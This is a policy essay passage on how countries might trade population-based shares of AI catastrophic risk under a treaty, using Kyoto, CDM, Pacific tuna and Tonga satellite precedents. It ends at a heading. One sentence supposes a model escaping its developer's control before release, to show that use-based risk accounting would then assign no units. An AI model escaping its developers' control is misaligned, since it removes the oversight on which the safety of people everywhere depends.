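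Inspectors then check how much risk each country's developers are creating, probably using a proxy such as adjusted computing power. They have to check the seller as well as the buyer, because if C has a hidden data centre, it may be selling units that it needs itself.

A and C sign a contract that fixes the number of units, the price, the years it covers and what happens if the treaty's rules change. A pays a third party, the registry moves the units to A's account, and the third party then pays C. A's government can then pass the units to its developers. At the end of the year, the government surrenders one unit for every unit of risk the developers created, and the registry cancels the surrendered units.

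Greenhouse gas allowances worked in much the same way. Article 3 of the Kyoto Protocol required each industrialised country to keep its emissions within an assigned amount, and a decision in UNFCCC (2005) let countries meet that commitment with allowances they had bought.

Suppose A now holds 700 units but its developers create 750 units of risk. C delivered what it promised, so A should be responsible for the extra 50. Under Kyoto, a country that exceeded its allowances lost 1.3 tonnes from its next allocation for every tonne of excess, and it could not sell allowances until it was back in good standing. That penalty suits carbon better than AI, because lower risk next year doesn't undo a catastrophe this year.

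Kyoto's accounting was also slow. Countries had until November 2015 to acquire the allowances they needed for 2008 to 2012. An AI treaty would have to make developers hold enough units before training a model, and inspectors would need the power to stop a training run that used more units than the developer held.

### Selling more than a country can spare

A government that is short of money might sell units its own developers need and leave its successor to deal with the shortage. Kyoto's negotiators tried to prevent this with a reserve. Each country had to keep allowances equal to the lower of two amounts: 90% of its assigned amount, or five times its most recently reviewed yearly emissions. (The first Kyoto period lasted five years.)

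The next table applies the same rule to the three-country example, using one year instead of five.

| Country | National share | Risk its developers create | 90% of share | Required reserve | Most it may sell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 700 | 90 | 90 | 10 |
| B | 300 | 100 | 270 | 100 | 200 |
| C | 600 | 0 | 540 | 0 | 600 |

The rule works well for B and C, which may sell exactly what they can spare. But A may sell 10 units even though it is already 600 short, so the reserve limits overselling without preventing it. This leeway lets countries sell early and buy back later, which is useful in a carbon market. For AI, it would be safer to let a country sell only the units it holds above its measured risk.

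C's reserve of zero causes a different problem. If an AI company wants to open a data centre in C in June, after C has sold all its units, the government would have to buy some back to cover it or turn the company away.

The treaty must also settle what happens to A's purchase if C has oversold. If the units stay valid, only C is in breach, and A has little reason to check C's accounts before buying. If they become void, A will check carefully, but it will pay less to countries whose inspectors it doesn't trust, and many of those countries will be poor. Keeping the units valid and enforcing a strict reserve would probably be better for surplus states.

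### Sale or lease?

C could sell this year's units or its right to receive units in every future year. Under a ten-year lease, A would receive C's units for ten years, and then C would receive them again.

Suppose C's share earns $10 million a year and C discounts future income at 10% a year. The permanent right is then worth $100 million today, and ten years of income is worth about $61 million. If A paid for a ten-year lease in advance, C would receive about three fifths of the sale price and get its share back in year 11. A government facing an election might still prefer the $100 million, which would leave later governments with no share to sell.

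These figures assume a constant price. If the price doubles in the third year, a country that leases one year at a time gets the full increase, while one that sold permanently gets none of it. Short leases are riskier if the price might fall, for example because developers find safer methods and need fewer units.

The contract also has to specify whether C is leasing out a percentage or a fixed number of units. Suppose C leases A 60% of the world's allowance, currently 600 units a year, and governments later halve the allowance. If the lease is for a percentage, A receives 300 units and has to cut its risk. If the lease is for 600 units a year, C has to buy the other 300 from someone else.

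Some of the risk may outlast a lease. Boats leave when a fishing lease ends, but the models that developers trained during a ten-year lease of AI risk would still exist, and the developers might still be running them. The treaty could require units for as long as a developer runs a dangerous model or keeps a copy. A would then have to renew the lease or shut its models down. That would give C a strong bargaining position, so A might insist on a permanent sale from the start.

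### What happens when one buyer is very large?

In a competitive permit market, who receives the permits first doesn't affect efficiency, because the firms or countries that value them most will buy them. *Enforcing Transferable Permit Systems in the Presence of Market Power* credits Robert Hahn with first showing that this result generally fails when some traders can influence the price. In *Market Power and Transferable Property Rights* (1984), Hahn modelled a market in which one firm is large enough to move the price and all the others take it as given.

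A large buyer knows that each extra permit it buys raises the price of all the others. If it receives *a* permits for free and uses *q*, it stops buying when:

value of one more permit = price + (q − a) × rise in price from buying one more

A firm that receives fewer permits than it needs stops buying while an extra permit is still worth more to it than the price, which keeps the price down. If it receives more than it needs, it sells too few, which keeps the price up. Its incentive to influence the price disappears only when it receives exactly as many permits as it will use.

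With equal shares, the United States would receive far fewer units than it needs, so it would have a strong incentive to hold down the price. Contraction and convergence would delay this problem, because the United States would have little to buy at first.

A small example shows how much the number of traders matters. The buyers start with no units, and the x-th unit they buy is worth 100 − x to them (say, in millions of dollars), so the tenth is worth 90. The sellers require x for the x-th unit, because they sell the units they value least first.

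| Market | Units sold | Price | Sellers receive | Sellers' gain | Buyers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many buyers and many sellers | 50 | 50 | 2,500 | 1,250 | 1,250 |
| One buyer, many sellers | 33 | 33 | 1,111 | 556 | 1,667 |
| Many buyers, one seller | 33 | 67 | 2,222 | 1,667 | 556 |

The exact quantity in the last two rows is 33⅓. The sellers' gain is the money they receive minus the least they would have accepted. With many traders, the price settles at 50, where the last unit is worth the same to both sides. A single buyer stops at 33 because one more unit would cost it about 34 and raise the price of each of the other 33 by 1. The total added cost would be about 67, which is what the unit is worth to it. The sellers then gain less than half of what they would with many traders. If they join together and face many buyers, they gain three times as much as with the single buyer.

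If China also becomes a buyer, the United States will have to compete with it for shares. Godal, an economist who applied this kind of model to the Kyoto market, notes that others have extended Hahn's work to several large traders. In the example, two equal buyers who act separately would buy 40 units at a price of 40. If they agreed to buy together, the price would fall back to 33.

A single buyer could also face a single seller. Their combined gain would be largest if they traded 50 units, but any average price between 25 and 75 would leave both better off than no deal. The price would depend on which side could more easily do without a deal.

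In the example, 17 units that would be sold in a competitive market go unsold when there is only one buyer or only one seller. This lowers the total risk only if nobody uses those units later. If the sellers can save them and sell them next year, the risk is postponed.

### Why might a surplus state accept almost nothing?

The sellers in the example want payment for every unit because they have other uses for it. A country without frontier developers may have no other use for its units. If they expire in December, selling them for a dollar is better than keeping them.

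Suppose the sellers hold 60 units that are worthless to them, and the buyers' values are the same as before. If many buyers compete, the price is 40 per unit and the sellers receive 2,400. A single buyer could offer 1 per unit, and each seller, acting alone, would do better to accept than to let its units expire, so the sellers would receive 60 in total. If they held 120 units, which is more than the buyers want at any price, the price would fall to zero even with many buyers.

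A surplus state could refuse a very low offer if it had a better use for its units. If it could bank them, it would accept no less than it expected to earn by selling them later. If it could retire them, it would get at least some safety, although people in other countries would get most of the benefit. The right to bank or retire units could therefore raise the price even if no country used it.

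A group of surplus states could also agree to sell only jointly. With 60 units between them and many buyers, they would do best to sell 50 at a price of 50 and leave 10 unsold, for a total of 2,500. That is only slightly more than they would get from competition between many buyers, but joint selling matters far more when there is a single buyer or a large glut of units. Eight Pacific countries have tried joint selling with fish.

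### The Vessel Day Scheme

The Parties to the Nauru Agreement (PNA) are eight Pacific island countries: the Federated States of Micronesia, Kiribati, the Marshall Islands, Nauru, Palau, Papua New Guinea, Solomon Islands and Tuvalu. Their waters supply most of the region's skipjack, the tuna in most cans. Foreign fleets do most of the fishing, and for decades they could keep fees low by negotiating with each government separately.

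The Vessel Day Scheme began on 1 December 2007 (PNA, 2010). It limits the total number of days that purse seiners, ships that catch whole schools of tuna in a large net, may fish in PNA members' waters. Each member gets a share of the days and sells them to fishing companies. The members agree on a minimum price, and they can trade days or offer them for sale in a common pool. Satellite trackers show where the boats are. A company that buys a day gets no right to fish the following year, so the scheme works like a very short lease.

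The minimum price of a fishing day was $8,000 in 2016, but Transform Aqorau, who had run the PNA's office, said in Devpolicy Blog's *Pacific tuna fisheries* (2016) that days were selling for about $11,000 to $12,000. The members said their revenue had grown by more than 500% in six years, according to National Fisherman's *Pacific tuna fleet sticks to fishing days*. Revenue rose from about $60 million in 2010 to $500 million in 2018, according to SeafoodSource's *PNA posts record-setting USD 500 million in revenues for 2018*. A member that had sold its days permanently in 2010 would have missed nearly all of that increase.

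The PNA supplied most of these figures, and nobody knows what its members would have earned without the scheme. Higher tuna prices might explain part of the growth. But Aqorau expected the price of a day to keep rising while tuna prices were falling, because the members' own fleets were growing and fewer days were left for foreigners. That suggests scarcity caused much of the growth.

The scheme did less to limit the catch, which Aqorau acknowledged had grown across the region. Because it sells days at sea, a fishing company has a reason to buy equipment that catches more fish per day. A developer that pays for computing power would likewise have a reason to get more capability out of each chip. New Zealand argued for limits on the catch itself, but the members voted unanimously to keep selling days. PNA's *Palau Arrangement for the Management of the Western Pacific Fishery as Amended* (2024)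 gives the scheme's purpose as helping members to maximise their net economic returns from the sustainable use of tuna.

In 2015 Kiribati closed a protected area of more than 400,000 square kilometres to commercial fishing, and six years later it announced that it would reopen it. According to Saving Seafood's *Kiribati moves to open Phoenix Islands Protected Area to fishing* (2021), the government said that demand for its permits had fallen by 8%, at a cost of roughly $60 million to $140 million, and that this would also affect its future share of the fishing days. Shares of AI risk based on population would avoid this effect on future shares, because a country that left its share unused would receive the same share the next year.

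Surplus states in an AI treaty could copy the islands' minimum price and common pool, but they would lack the islands' main advantage, which is the power to keep out buyers who don't pay. The tuna are in the islands' own waters, where a boat without a licence risks arrest. Nigeria has no way to keep an American company out of data centres that are mostly in the United States. The islands can also sell to competing fleets from Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, China and the United States, while states selling shares of AI risk would have one main customer.

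### Tonga's satellite positions

A satellite about 36,000 kilometres above the equator circles the earth once a day, so it stays over the same spot. Only a limited number of satellites can use this orbit without interfering with one another's signals. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, registers claims to positions in the orbit, and only governments can file them.

In 1990 Tonga, a Pacific kingdom of about 100,000 people with no satellites, applied for 16 orbital positions to lease out. After protests from Intelsat, the organisation that then ran most international satellite links, it accepted six, and later increased its holdings to nine. The idea came from Matt Nilson, an American living in Tonga. In 1988 he had set up a private company, Tongasat, which became the kingdom's exclusive agent. *Public Service Association Incorporation v Kingdom of Tonga* (Supreme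 Court of Tonga, 2018) states that Princess Salote Pilolevu Tuita, daughter of the king at the time, owned 80% of the company and Nilson owned 20%.

Tongasat and the government shared the income from leases. At first the government was to receive half of the net income. A 1994 contract changed this to a percentage of gross revenue, and from 1997 the government's share was 60% of any revenue above $15 million a year. Kaniva Tonga's *Appeal court sides with Tongasat over its tax assessment dispute* (2018) describes the company's share as half. Tongasat paid all the costs, including those of obtaining and keeping the positions.

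In 2006 Tongasat discovered that a Chinese state agency had put a satellite in one of Tonga's positions, 130° East, without permission. Tonga decided to give up its priority there permanently instead of leasing it. Its negotiators asked for $75 million and called the price non-negotiable, but two years later they settled for $49.9 million. Late in the talks, China also insisted on calling the money grant aid. China already had its satellite in place and could wait, while Tonga needed money to rebuild after riots in its capital.

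China paid in two instalments, in 2008 and 2011. The prime minister had agreed to split the first equally between the government and Tongasat, and to use part of the government's half to clear the company's debts to the government. Tongasat received 93% of the total, partly in cash and partly as cancelled debts. Matangi Tonga's *Tongasat not entitled to receive multi-million Chinese grant-aid for Tonga, court decides* (2018) reports that Tongasat's share was more than $46 million, which left the government about $3.5 million better off.

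A public-sector union and the politician ʻAkilisi Pōhiva, who later became prime minister, sued the government and Tongasat. In August 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that the Chinese payments were public money and that the government had broken the law by spending them without parliament's approval. It also found that Tongasat's contract covered income from the company's operations but gave the company no right to a share when the kingdom disposed of a position outright.

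The ruling did not recover the money. The judge held that the union and Pōhiva could ask the court to declare the payments unlawful but had no right to demand repayment on the kingdom's behalf. The kingdom could have claimed the money back itself but never did, and the judge noted that nobody had explained why, even though Pōhiva was by then prime minister.

Tongasat appealed. The Court of Appeal of Tonga refused to admit new evidence. In *Friendly Islands Satellite Communications Ltd v Public Service Association Inc* (2019), it ordered the company to deposit a further 35,000 paʻanga (about $15,000) toward its opponents' legal costs. If the company didn't pay by 1 November 2019, the appeal would stop until further order. No later ruling is known, so the 2018 decision appears to stand. RNZ (2019) reported that Pōhiva had alleged in a sworn statement that the princess had stripped the company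 of all its significant financial assets. The company's lawyers did not dispute this in their court filings, and declined to answer RNZ's questions because of the appeal.

Tonga shows that a small country can earn money from an international right it can't use itself, and that a contract for sharing rent may not cover a sale. Before its first deal, a surplus state should have a law that specifies who receives the money and lets citizens sue for it. An AI treaty could also require the registry to publish every payment, including aid, that a buyer makes in connection with a transfer.

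### Can surplus states raise the price?

Joint selling would help most if the United States couldn't easily do without the group's units. Suppose the allowance equalled today's AI computing power, and the United States was willing to cut its use and buy only 40 of the 68 spare percentage points. If India alone refused to sell, the United States could still buy all 40 from the other sellers, who would have 50. But India and the African Union together have almost 37 points. If both refused, the United States could buy only about 31, so it would have to deal with them.

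Each member of such a group would be tempted to cheat. If the group sells at 67 and holds some units back, one small country can offer all its own units at 65. Eight island governments can watch each other for this, but more than a hundred countries would find it difficult. A stronger arrangement would put everyone's spare units in one sales office, which would divide the proceeds by population. Members could then not undercut each other, because they would have no units to sell themselves.

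A price floor would be easier to agree on. In the earlier example, suppose the registry refuses any transfer below 50. The single buyer then takes 50 units instead of 33, because buying more no longer raises the price. The sellers' gain rises from 556 to 1,250, as if there were many buyers, but the buyer uses 17 more units of risk. A floor above 50 would reduce sales, and a floor of 67 would bring them back to 33 units at twice the original price. Governments that want both safety and income should therefore set the floor above the competitive price, if they can work out what it is. They would also need to watch for secret rebates, such as a seller's promise to buy overpriced American chips.

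Auctions make prices public, but they can't create competition, and a lone bidder will pay only the minimum price. Auctions would work much better if OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other developers had to bid against each other. The American government could prevent this by making one agency buy for all of them, as Hahn's model suggests it should if it wants a low price. To protect the sellers, the treaty would have to require companies to bid separately and forbid them to coordinate.

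Limits on how much one country may buy would leave some of the permitted risk unused, but they would hurt the sellers if there is only one buyer. If the buyer in the example may buy no more than 25 units, it will pay only 25 for each, and the sellers' gain will drop to about 313. The limits would need a price floor as well.

### What could the buyers do in return?

A large buyer could try to break up the group by offering one member a better deal, or offer military protection in exchange for cheap units. It could wait until December, when expiring units are nearly worthless to their owners. Or it could exceed its share first and negotiate afterwards, as China did when it put its satellite in Tonga's position.

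A buyer's most serious threat is to leave the agreement. The American tuna fleet used something like this threat against the Pacific islands. Saving Seafood's *Pacific fisheries to get higher fees in US deal for 2016* (2015) reports that the islands were to receive higher fees for fewer fishing days under a one-year deal for 2016. The boat owners then said they could not afford all the days they had agreed to buy. In January 2016 the United States gave notice that it would withdraw from the treaty that gave its boats access. It stayed only after the two sides negotiated new terms, which let the fleet buy fewer days.

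Buyers have also left climate agreements. When the United States abandoned Kyoto in 2001, countries with spare allowances lost the largest buyer they had expected. Canada announced in 2011 that it would withdraw, and its environment minister said meeting its target would mean sending about 14 billion Canadian dollars to other countries.

In the worked example, a buyer that left the treaty could use 100 units for free, which would be worth 5,000 to it. Inside the treaty, it gains 1,667 if it can hold the price down to 33, 1,250 at the competitive price of 50, and 556 at the joint sellers' price of 67. So it will stay only if the treaty's other benefits, such as limits on its rivals and a lower chance of catastrophe, are worth at least 3,333, 3,750 or 4,444 respectively. Joint selling increases the buyer's incentive to leave, but by less than accepting a limit at all does.

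Trade sanctions or restrictions on chip-making equipment could make leaving more expensive, but surplus states control little that a frontier state needs. They would also lose more from a buyer's departure than the Pacific islands would have. If the American fleet had left, the islands would have lost some income but could have sold their fishing days to someone else. If the United States left an AI treaty, the surplus states would lose their main customer, and their people would face whatever risk American developers chose to create.

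## Who gained when developing countries sold carbon credits?

Only a few poor countries could sell fishing days or satellite positions, but almost any developing country could sell carbon credits. Under the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), part of the Kyoto Protocol, developing countries earned about 2.5 billion credits for cutting emissions, and industrialised countries used many of them to meet their targets. China earned the most credits and Africa earned very few. Some of the largest profits came from chemical plants that made a gas for refrigerators.

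### How a project earned credits

Suppose a company in India plans a wind farm on an electricity grid that mostly burns coal. Shishlov and Bellassen (2012), in *10 Lessons from 10 Years of the CDM*, describe the steps it would have followed:

1. The company estimates a baseline, meaning the emissions that would occur without the wind farm. It must also argue that the project is additional, which means that nobody would build it without the money from credits.
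2. The Indian government approves the project and confirms that it fits the country's policy on sustainable development.
3. An independent auditor checks the plan, and the CDM Executive Board, a UN body, registers it.
4. The company builds the wind farm and records how much electricity it produces. A second auditor checks the records.
5. The board issues one credit for every tonne by which emissions stayed below the baseline.

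As a formula:

credits = baseline emissions − actual emissions

If the baseline is 100,000 tonnes a year and the wind farm emits nothing, it earns 100,000 credits a year. The board sends 2% of them to a fund that helps countries adapt to climate change, and the company can sell the other 98,000. Most of the demand came from European companies, which could surrender a credit in place of one of their own emission allowances.

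### Why a credit differs from a national share

A country doesn't need a baseline to sell part of a national share. In the three-country example, C may sell its 600 units of risk even though its developers create none. In a scheme like the CDM, C would earn nothing because it has no risk to reduce. B, whose developers create 100 units, could earn at most 100 credits, and only by closing down all its developers.

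Credits can also push total emissions above the ceiling. When one industrialised country sold a Kyoto allowance to another, the seller's limit fell by a tonne. India had no limit, so every credit it sold added a tonne to what industrialised countries could emit. Shishlov and Bellassen compare issuing credits to issuing money, which causes inflation unless the economy produces something of equal value, just as each credit has to be matched by a real cut in emissions.

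Suppose C claimed that its companies had been about to create 200 units of risk, and earned 200 credits for stopping them. If the claim was false and A used the credits, the world's risk would rise by 200 units, because C had not reduced anything. Shares based on population avoid this problem because no country has to prove what it would otherwise have done.

The CDM's trouble with false baselines is therefore a weak argument against national shares. Its other problems would be harder to avoid. Like sellers of carbon credits, sellers of shares would depend on a foreign market whose rules they did not control, and someone in each selling country would have to decide who kept the money.

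### Where did the credits come from?

By the end of October 2012 the board had issued about 1.04 billion credits. The next table shows each host country's percentage of these credits, from UNFCCC's *Distribution of CERs issued by Host Party* (2012), and its credits per person, based on approximate populations that year.

| Country or group | Share of all credits | Credits per person |
|---|---|---|
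| China | 60.1% | 0.46 |
| India | 14.7% | 0.12 |
| South Korea | 9.0% | 1.9 |
| Brazil | 7.2% | 0.37 |
| Africa | 1.2% to 3.1% | 0.01 to 0.03 |

Africa's share of the credits was between 1.2% and 3.1%. The UN figures list only two African countries separately, Egypt with 0.8% and South Africa with 0.4%. They group the smallest sellers from all continents as "other parties" with 1.9%, and some of these were African. Even at 3.1%, Africans earned less than a sixtieth as many credits per person as South Koreans, who were already rich.

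If every credit had earned €10, the total would have been about €10 billion. Africa would have received at most €320 million. It had nearly a fifth of the developing world's people, so an equal split per person would have given it about €2 billion.

The total had more than doubled to 2.36 billion by the end of 2023, according to UNFCCC's *Distribution of CERs issued by Host Party* (2023). China and India were still first and second, Brazil had overtaken South Korea, and Egypt was still the largest African seller. UNFCCC (2025) puts the total at just over 2.457 billion by November 2025, from 7,830 projects and 346 larger programmes.

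A 2011 study for the UN Environment Programme argued that the usual complaint about Africa was misleading because it came from counting projects per country. The study found that the spread looked "remarkably equal" after adjusting for the size of each country's economy and emissions, according to a summary by the Canadian research institute IISD (2011). The least developed countries did better than others by some measures, such as the share of national emissions that CDM projects covered.

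Adjusting for emissions is a fair way to defend the CDM as a means of finding emissions to cut, since Chad could hardly sell as many reductions as China. But the adjustment assumes that countries with little pollution should have little to sell, which supporters of equal per-person rights reject. For AI, the same adjustment would leave most countries with nothing to sell, because their developers create almost no catastrophic risk.

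Paperwork costs also favoured large projects, because a company had to pay consultants and auditors whether its project earned a thousand credits or a million. Wara's *Measuring the Clean Development Mechanism's Performance and Potential* found that the 45 largest registered projects, 5% of the total, accounted for 64% of the credits that registered projects were expected to earn by the end of 2012. Renewable energy made up 60% of all the projects under way but only 28% of the expected credits. National shares would be simpler to sell, because a government could offer its whole surplus in one contract without designing a project first.

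### Nineteen chemical plants

Factories that make HCFC-22, a coolant that is also an ingredient of Teflon, produce a waste gas called HFC-23. Under the CDM's rules, a tonne of this gas counted as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide because it traps so much heat, so a factory earned 11,700 credits for each tonne it destroyed.

Nineteen projects did this, eleven of them in China and five in India. By January 2014 they had earned about a third of all the credits issued, according to *Moving from the CDM to "various approaches"* (Shishlov and Bellassen, 2014).

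Wara, a law professor at Stanford, calculated what a coolant factory could earn when credits sold for €10. Each kilogram of coolant it made also produced about 30 grams of HFC-23 as waste. Destroying that waste cost about €0.09 and earned 0.351 credits, worth €3.51. The coolant itself sold for about €1.60, so the factory earned more than twice as much from destroying the waste as from selling the coolant.

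The profit was so large because the price of credits depended little on the cost of destroying HFC-23. European companies would pay almost as much for a credit as they would otherwise have spent on cutting a tonne of emissions themselves or buying an allowance. Shishlov and Bellassen put European industry's cost of cutting one more tonne at an average of $21 between 2008 and 2012, while destroying the equivalent amount of HFC-23 cost 10 to 20 cents. Wara (2006) estimated that buyers paid 10 to 100 times the cost of most CDM reductions.

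The factories together expected about 80 million credits a year, which would be worth €800 million at €10 each. Wara cites an estimate that destroying all the HFC-23 from developing countries would cost about $31 million a year. He would have preferred a fund that paid factories only the cost of destroying the gas, like the one rich countries set up to help developing countries phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

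Shishlov and Bellassen find criticism of the factories' profits partly unfair, because probably nobody would have destroyed the gas in those countries if the CDM had not revealed how cheap it was to do so. They compare the CDM to a search engine for cheap ways to cut emissions. But they agree that once the search has succeeded, paying every seller the market price is a poor use of climate money.

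A fund that covered only costs would pay nothing to a surplus state in an AI treaty, because leaving its share unused costs the state nothing. Any payment would therefore be profit of the kind Wara objected to. A buyer's government would probably make the same objection, and it would be harder to answer than in the CDM, where the chemical plants at least had to build incinerators.

### Making more gas to destroy

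A factory that earned more from destroying its waste than from selling its product had a reason to make more waste. It could make more coolant, or run the plant less carefully so that each kilogram of coolant came with more HFC-23.

The Executive Board tried to prevent both. It admitted only factories that had operated for at least three years between 2000 and 2004, and it would not give credits for HFC-23 above 3% of the coolant's weight. The chemical company DuPont had argued for a limit based on the best factories, because its American plant produced as little as 1.3%. A factory at 3% earned 2.3 times as many credits per kilogram of coolant as a factory at 1.3% would have.

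The nineteen factories reported an average of 2.99%, which is suspiciously close to the board's figure of 3%. This could have an innocent explanation, because the board had chosen 3% as a rough average of what factories in developing countries reported. It had data from only two of the nineteen at the time, but the others may have had similar equipment. The growth in production is also suspicious. Coolant production at the participating plants for which Wara had data grew by 50% during the years used to set baselines, when analysts had expected 33%. Wara calls this evidence circumstantial, because demand for the coolant might also have grown faster than analysts expected.

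Barring new factories from the CDM limited the cheating, but it also left them with no reason to destroy their waste. Shishlov and Bellassen cite an estimate by the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, that 17 Chinese plants outside the CDM were releasing HFC-23 equivalent to about 140 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, more than the 19 CDM projects destroyed.

Governments also had a reason to tolerate pollution. If China had ordered its factories to destroy the gas, the reductions would not have been voluntary and might not have earned credits. The board later set cut-off dates so that some new laws would not count against a project. National shares would instead give governments a reason to regulate, because a country that banned risky AI projects at home would have more units to sell.

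### Who kept the money?

China let its factories sell the credits but took 65% of the revenue from HFC-23 projects. A kilogram of coolant earned €3.51 in credits, of which the government received €2.28 and the factory kept €1.14 after paying to destroy the HFC-23. Wara calculated that if the price of credits rose above about €15, it would again make sense for factories to produce the coolant just for the credits, even after the tax.

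The money was meant for sustainable development. Wara wrote in 2008 that the fund's revenue exceeded $2 billion and that it had not yet paid any of this out. China must still have been expecting most of that revenue, because the board had issued only 103 million credits worldwide by the start of that year.

Traders and investment funds gained by buying credits before the board issued them. A fund might pay a factory €10 per credit and take the loss if the project failed. Issued credits sold for about 80% of the price of a European allowance.

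The next table shows who would gain from one Chinese HFC-23 credit. It uses Wara's figures and an assumed European allowance price of €20. It leaves out consultants' fees and the 2% levy.

| Who | How | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| European company | pays €16 for a credit instead of €20 for an allowance | €4.00 |
| Traders and funds | buy at €10 and sell at €16, minus losses on failed projects | €6.00 |
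| Chinese government | taxes the factory's €10 at 65% | €6.50 |
| Factory owner | keeps the rest after destroying the gas | €3.24 |
| Destroying the gas | incinerator and running costs | €0.26 |
| Local residents | no direct payment | €0 |

The Chinese government gets the largest part because it taxed this kind of project heavily. Without the tax, the factory owner would keep almost €10. In practice, the traders would have kept less than €6, since that money had to cover credits that never arrived. Competition between traders could also have narrowed the gap between the two prices.

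Residents might benefit if the government spent its €6.50 on them, but the CDM did not require it to. Each host country decided for itself whether a project contributed to sustainable development. Shishlov and Bellassen report that the CDM had no standard test for this and no monitoring, and that evaluations of the results were mixed. They also say some hydroelectric projects harmed local communities. People living beside the coolant factories would hardly have noticed the destruction of HFC-23, because the harm it prevented was to the world's climate.

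A state selling its unused share of the AI risk limit would be more like a state selling HFC-23 credits than one selling credits from a wind farm or a clinic. The sale would need no workers and build nothing that residents could use, so residents would gain only if their government shared the money.

### Did the credits stand for real reductions?

Gas-fired power stations in China show why it was hard to tell which projects depended on money from carbon credits. An average coal plant emits about 0.92 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour and an efficient gas plant about 0.35, so a company that built gas instead of coal could claim to have saved 0.57 tonnes per megawatt-hour. But China planned to build 23 gas plants between 2005 and 2009 in any case, because it wanted cleaner air and customers for a pipeline it had built. Wara found that nearly every new gas plant was applying for credits,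 and he doubted that so many of them depended on the money.

In 2016, Martin Cames and colleagues assessed many more CDM projects for the European Commission. They concluded that the claimed reductions were unlikely to be both additional and free of overstatement for 85% of the projects they covered, and very likely to be both for 2%. They judged projects by type and did not measure each one.

Raphael Calel and colleagues used a more direct test on wind farms in India. They looked for farms that earned credits but appeared at least as profitable as farms built without them. By this measure, at least 52% of the credits approved for Indian wind power went to farms that companies would very likely have built anyway. The true figure could be higher, because the test detects only the most obvious cases.

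In 2024, Benedict Probst and colleagues combined the results of earlier studies of the CDM and other crediting schemes. They estimated that less than 16% of the credits in their sample represented real reductions. The figure was much higher for HFC-23 projects, at 68%, because a factory had no reason to destroy the gas except to earn credits. It was 11% for cleaner cooking stoves.

Cleaner stoves can spare a family from breathing smoke every day, while destroying HFC-23 at a chemical plant does almost nothing for the people nearby. A buyer who wanted to help poor households might therefore have chosen the stoves, but one who wanted genuine reductions would have chosen the plant, and a single price per tonne could not reward both aims.

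A false credit still made money for the seller and saved money for the buyer. It harmed everyone affected by climate change, including people in countries that sold no credits.

### When the main buyer changed its rules

Credits that had sold for more than €20 in 2008 cost less than €1 by the end of 2012. European factories needed fewer credits after the recession, while developing countries kept earning more credits and surplus allowances from Russia and Ukraine competed with those credits. The European Union had also limited how many credits its companies could use. Shishlov and Bellassen expected in 2012 that these limits would leave projects registered after that year with only a few government buyers.

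From April 2013 the European Union banned credits from HFC-23 projects. It had good reason to distrust the credits, but the ban removed the factories' main market. Even without the ban, a Chinese factory that sold credits at 50 cents would have kept only about 6 cents per kilogram of coolant after tax, less than the 9 cents it cost to destroy the gas. Shishlov and Bellassen warned that the nineteen projects might release the equivalent of 80 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year if nobody found another way to pay them or force them to keep destroying the gas.

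Surplus states could lose their main customer in the same way, even if the United States stayed in the AI treaty, because Congress could decide, perhaps for good reasons, that shares from certain countries were unreliable. A long contract would help only if the buyer honoured it. A country that had spent the income on nurses' salaries would find the loss harder to cope with than a factory that could switch off an incinerator.

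About 837 million credits, a third of all those issued, were still unused in November 2025. UNFCCC figures show that 423 million of these were in the account where credits are held before reaching their owners. The Executive Board issued about 123 million new credits in the year to August 2023, but only six million between September 2024 and July 2025 (UNFCCC, 2025).

The CDM is now closing. Companies had until 30 June 2026 to request new credits and have until 31 December 2026 to cancel existing credits or move eligible ones to a new mechanism under the Paris Agreement. On 1 July 2027, the registry will cancel any credits still pending there whose owners have not paid the administrative fee.

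Mayer Brown's *COP30 Approves Key Decisions On Paris Agreement Market Mechanisms* (2025) describes the new mechanism as the CDM's replacement. Many old projects may not transfer to it. According to Fastmarkets' *Host country approvals narrow PACM pipeline*, 1,097 of the 1,512 individual projects proposed for transfer still lacked their host government's approval after the June deadline. They could have earned up to 490 million credits for 2021 to 2025.

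National Sustainability News' *UN issues first carbon credits under Paris* reports that the first credits under the new mechanism went to a project that distributes efficient cooking stoves in Myanmar. Stove projects are also central to a dispute over how strict the new rules should be. UA.News' *COP31 draft decision calls for review of UN carbon market rules* cites a 2024 study which found that stove projects may have received about ten times as many credits as they deserved. The new mechanism therefore uses cautious estimates and makes stove developers set aside some credits in case the forests they claim to protect burn down.

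At the COP31 climate summit in Antalya, India, China and many of the poorest countries complained that these precautions together could make projects unprofitable. A draft decision called for a review of how the rules affect the number of credits and their price. The European Union and Switzerland opposed lowering the standards, and so did Senegal, a developing country that could sell credits itself.

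## Would AI development move to populous countries with unused shares?

Some development might move if the treaty counted a model's risk against the country where it is trained. An American company that ran short of permits at home could then train its models in India, which would have plenty. If the treaty instead counted the risk against the country where the company has its headquarters, moving the work to India would not reduce the number of permits the United States needed.

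### Which country does the risk count against?

Suppose an American company trains a model in India, stores its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) in Norway, and sells access worldwide. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model. Inspectors rate the model at 100 units of risk. Americans account for 25% of its use and Indians for 15%. These figures are invented.

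| The treaty counts risk where | Who needs units | How the company could change this |
|---|---|---|
| the company trains the model | India 100 | train somewhere else |
| the company has its headquarters | United States 100 | move its headquarters |
| the company keeps the weights | Norway 100 | move a file |
| people use the model | United States 25, India 15, others 60 | block users in some countries |

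Counting by training site is easiest for inspectors, because they can visit the data centre. Counting by headquarters puts the burden on the government with the most power over the company, since American courts can fine it and jail its managers. Counting by the location of the weights would hardly work, because the company could move them to Bangladesh the day before an inspection. A trillion weights take up about a terabyte, which a fast connection can send to another continent in under fifteen minutes.

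Climate negotiators faced a similar choice. Countries report the emissions produced on their own territory, so if a Chinese factory makes a washing machine for a German family, the factory's emissions count against China. Consumption-based accounts would assign them to Germany. Steven Davis and Ken Caldeira estimated in 2010 that 23% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions came from making goods consumed in other countries. Counting by consumption removes the reward for moving a factory abroad, but it requires estimates of the emissions behind millions of traded products. Territorial accounts mostly require records of fuel use.

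Counting AI risk by use would also remove the reward for training abroad. But a model that escaped its developer's control before release would have no users, so no country would need units for it. A treaty could instead divide the risk, for example by counting 60 of a model's 100 units where the company trains it and 40 where people use it. The parts would have to add up to 100. Governments never agreed on how to divide the emissions from fuel for international ships and planes, and the Kyoto Protocol left those emissions out of every country's limit.

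### Would a spare share attract a data centre?

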